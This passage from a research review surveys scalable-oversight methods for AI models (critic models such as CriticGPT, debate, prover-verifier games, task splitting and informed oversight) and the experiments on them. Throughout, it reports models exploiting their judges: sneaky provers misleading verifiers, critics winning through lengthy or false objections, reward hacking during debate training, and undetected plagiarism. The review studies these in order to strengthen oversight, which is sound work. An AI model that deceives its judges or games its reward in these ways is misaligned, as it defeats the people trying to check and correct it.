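The disagreement is therefore mainly about models more capable than the people and programs that check them. The existing experiments provide little evidence about such models, but they show that some exploits are much harder to notice than others. Liu and colleagues found the exploit in their study by reading the model's answers. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study also read the answers, but they accepted more of the wrong ones after the model was trained than before.

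## Giving the judge help

The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues worked alone and had a few minutes to judge a persuasive answer. A judge can get help in several ways. A second model can point out flaws, two models can argue in front of the judge, developers can train a model to write answers that are easy to check, or someone can split the task into parts. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors could not grade without help. Most of these methods rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

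### Critics

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The judge checks these criticisms and then grades the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI in which people looked for problems in short summaries. People who saw eight criticisms from a model found about 50% more problems than people who worked alone. When the writer of a summary had hidden a flaw in it on purpose, people found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

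The researchers also compared how well a model could produce good summaries, recognise flawed ones and explain the flaws. To put the three abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the summaries that each ability led to:

- For producing, they took the average quality of the model's summaries.
- For recognising, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed.
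- For explaining, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder problem.

Recognising led to better summaries than explaining did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The models could apparently detect flaws that they did not put into words. But explaining worked better than recognising for addition and for reading questions with several possible answers.

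OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs and recorded them, so that there were known errors to find. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

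CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, second reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. Some of this difference may arise because the answers reviewed with critiques were only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

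CriticGPT's main weakness was inventing flaws. Critics that listed more problems found more real bugs but also more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the model did by itself. But McAleese and Trębacz report in OpenAI's announcement of the model that trainers sometimes graded answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug.

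Even so, a critic that invents some flaws can improve training. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones, so that each round of selection doubles the odds that a program is correct. If a critic's help lowers those rates to 75%, because of the invented bugs, and 15%, each round multiplies the odds by five. McAleese and colleagues did not test this effect, because training a coding model with and without the critic's help would have been too expensive. They also warn that a critic may introduce consistent errors, which training would reinforce.

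Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested whether a critic can help a model stronger than itself. The critic solved 40% of the problems from two years of the AIME competition, and the stronger model solved 71.7%. After revising its answers using the critiques, the stronger model reached 75%, a gain of about two problems in sixty. The gain was smaller when the critiques were poor.

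### The idea of debate

A critic can be wrong, so it may need a critic of its own. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this into a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, and each model is trained to win.

Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports or every possible destination, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an assumption to test in each setting.

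Their theoretical argument extends the comparison between P and NP. It replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, and it assumes that both debaters play perfectly. What the program can settle then depends on how much the debaters say:

- Without debaters, it can settle only questions in P, which it can answer by itself.
- If one model supplies a certificate, it can settle questions in NP.
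- If Alice makes a proposal and Bob makes an objection, it can settle whether any proposal survives every possible objection.
- If they keep taking turns, for a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the question, it can settle every question in *PSPACE*. This is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She also has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. If she says 95 and 75, Bob points to the upper half, which actually contains 73. Alice must then split that half, and they continue in the same way. After about ten splits, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice had given the true total, she could have told the truth at every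 split, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

For primes below a hundred-digit number, about 330 splits would be enough, so the judge has little work to do. But the debaters have to know the true counts, and computing the total would take about $10^{50}$ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. The argument shows that a weak judge can supervise an extremely capable debater, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a debater.

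### Making honest debate practical

Later theorists have tried to reduce how much computation the honest debater needs. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

The honest debater can still lose if it cannot find the mistake in its opponent's argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument for a false conclusion, and the honest debater has no short reply. For example, the honest debater may be sure that one of 500 steps is wrong without being able to tell which. According to *Debate Helps Weak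 Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a 2025 method called prover-estimator debate aims to reduce this risk.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of about a million simple operations, each with two inputs and one output, and every value is 0 or 1. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify this operation, then its two inputs and its output. In general, a calculation with $s$ operations requires the judge to read at most

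$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a million operations, that is 23. They prove that every problem that debate can solve efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes that Bob can always find an error if there is one, so it doesn't remove the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Experiments with debate

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with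 60%.

In the same study, a single adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to only 54% for model judges and 78% for human judges. Making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, but making single advisers more persuasive reduced it. In a debate, an opponent can rebut a misleading argument that the judge might not be able to rebut alone.

The judges had a lot to gain from these debates because the debaters had evidence that they lacked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. It again helped most judges when the debaters could read a hidden article, but judges who read the article themselves did better still. On maths, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

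| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Extra rounds of argument made no significant difference. Debate consistently did better than a single adviser, but the adviser was a weak baseline because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

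Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would explain the mixed results. Using programming problems and visual puzzles, they compared debate, in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer instead of being assigned a side, with letting the answer's author defend it alone. Debate helped in three of five pairs of models, raising an average of the judge's scores on right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish that these differences determine when debate helps.

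Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

People may gain more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. People chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser did not improve their accuracy. Groups whose votes were weighted did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

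These are real improvements, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

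### Training with a debate

All of these experiments used models that had already been trained. During training, the debaters can learn to exploit the judge, so a method that helps at first may stop helping. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style maths problems. One Gemini model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answer was right. The solver's grade was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's grade was the remaining share. The training grades did not use the correct answers.

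Without a critic, the solver's grades kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training. But the runs with a critic used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent half of each batch on the critic, so slower training may have delayed some of the reward hacking.

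The critiques also needed a length limit. In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques, and because the judge favoured length, it won on nearly every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but also removed useful detail. The paper also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, published in the same year, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections. A key difference is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Neither experiment shows how debate training works on tasks without a clear right answer.

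### Answers written to be checked

Developers can also train the model to make the judge's work easier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models for three roles. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A helpful *prover* earned high grades for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky prover earned high grades for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated the training over several rounds, so that the verifier learned from the sneaky prover's latest attempts to fool it.

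The helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used only the small verifier. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same process also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

Training a model to write clear solutions makes it less accurate than training it only to get the right answer. A model trained only for right answers can use any reasoning that works, including reasoning that a small verifier cannot follow. Prover-verifier training discourages such solutions even when they are correct. It also needs problems with known answers, which are used to label solutions as right or wrong for the verifier and to decide which prover to reward.

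*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and grades mathematical proofs. The developers first trained a grader to find problems in proofs, then used its grades to train the prover. A grader trained only to give the right mark could justify a low mark with an invented error, so the developers added *meta-verification*, which checks whether the problems the grader reports are real. They also rewarded the prover for finding and fixing faults in its own proof before submitting it.

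As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to grade. The developers responded by spending more computing power on grading each proof, which let them label new proofs automatically and train the grader on them. Better grading led to better proofs, which gave the grader harder material. Repeated checks often catch occasional grading errors, but if every check misses the same kind of gap in a proof, both the grader and the prover will learn from wrong labels.

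### Splitting the task

A judge who cannot grade a whole answer may be able to grade its parts. For example, to assess a summary of a long book, several people could each check the summary of one chapter. Another person could then check the book's summary against the chapter summaries without reading the book.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two such proposals. In *factored cognition*, a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a person answers hard questions with a model's help, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the person uses the new model to answer harder questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a related idea, *recursive reward modelling*, in which reward models help to train more capable models, which can then help people judge harder tasks.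 McAleese and colleagues regard CriticGPT as only the first step of such a process and do not know whether further steps would work.

Developers can also grade each step of a solution instead of only the result. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for this comes from maths and code, where individual steps often have answers a judge can check. Steps in agents' open-ended work often lack such answers, and according to the survey, it is too early to rank step-by-step grading, debate and recursive reward modelling for this kind of work.

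Splitting fails when the flaw is not in any one part. Each page of a company's accounts can look correct even if two pages count the same income. Some questions don't split into easier ones. For example, Saunders and colleagues write that how to solve climate change may depend on hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on the effects of climate change.

### Knowing how the model produced an answer

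A judge can't detect some faults from the answer alone. Suppose a judge has to grade short stories and reject plagiarism. A model can copy a passage from an obscure book in its training data, and a judge who has not read the book will see only a well-written passage. Even a judge who writes better than the model might have to search every book ever published to find the source, while the model only had to remember one. Paul Christiano calls this the *informed oversight* problem. A judge may need to know how the model produced an answer, and even a judge more capable than the model may not know this.

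One remedy is to give the judge a record of the work, such as the pages an agent opened and the experiments it ran. Such records were part of the evidence used in the integrity check that most of the AI-written research papers failed.

Another remedy is to give the critic the same knowledge as the writer. Saunders and colleagues tried this by training a single model to both write and criticise summaries. But their results suggest that a model may detect a flaw without explaining it. In the 2026 debate experiment, the critic could find a mistake in the written solution, but it could not see the solver's private reasoning, so it could not tell whether the solver had guessed the answer and made up the justification afterwards.

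### When nobody knows the answer

A critic can show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, for example by finding an input that makes a program crash. The methods therefore don't all require someone to know the answer, but each requires somebody to be able to do something that the judge cannot do alone:

| Method | What it needs | If nobody knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Someone who can point to a flaw | Helps if the flaw is visible without the right answer |
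| Debate | A debater who can refute the other's false claims | Helps in the same cases, but otherwise the more persuasive side may win |
| Prover-verifier training | Known answers during training | May make new answers easier to follow, but cannot train on them |
| Trained proof grader | A grader that can follow each step | Can help, because a valid proof establishes the answer |
| Splitting the task | Parts that someone can do or check | Can help if people can also combine the parts correctly |
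| Records of the work | Access to how the model produced the answer | Can expose copying or invented results, but not an honest mistake |

Much of the evidence comes from cases where one side knew more than the judge. Khan's debaters had read the story, and in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic could recognise right answers better than the judge. The 2026 training experiment is the best evidence that debate can work when nobody starts with the answer. The solver was initially slightly less accurate than the judge, neither had an answer key, and debate still improved the solver more than the judge's grades alone did. But the experiment used maths problems that the model could learn to solve, and a critic can point out many mistakes in them in a few sentences.

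A critic that is free to agree will not object when a question leads it to the same wrong answer as the solver. Developers can instead require one side to argue against the answer, even if it agrees. In Kenton et al. (2024), weak judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer when an opponent argued against it than when a single adviser defended it. They were slightly worse at accepting right answers, because the opponent argued against those too.

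On some questions, the judge cannot tell which side is right, whatever objections the debaters raise. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater that admits ignorance and can show that the question is too hard to settle. If this reward is too easy to earn, debaters will call every question unanswerable. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice when a debater answers confidently instead of admitting ignorance and its opponent cannot show that the confidence is unjustified.
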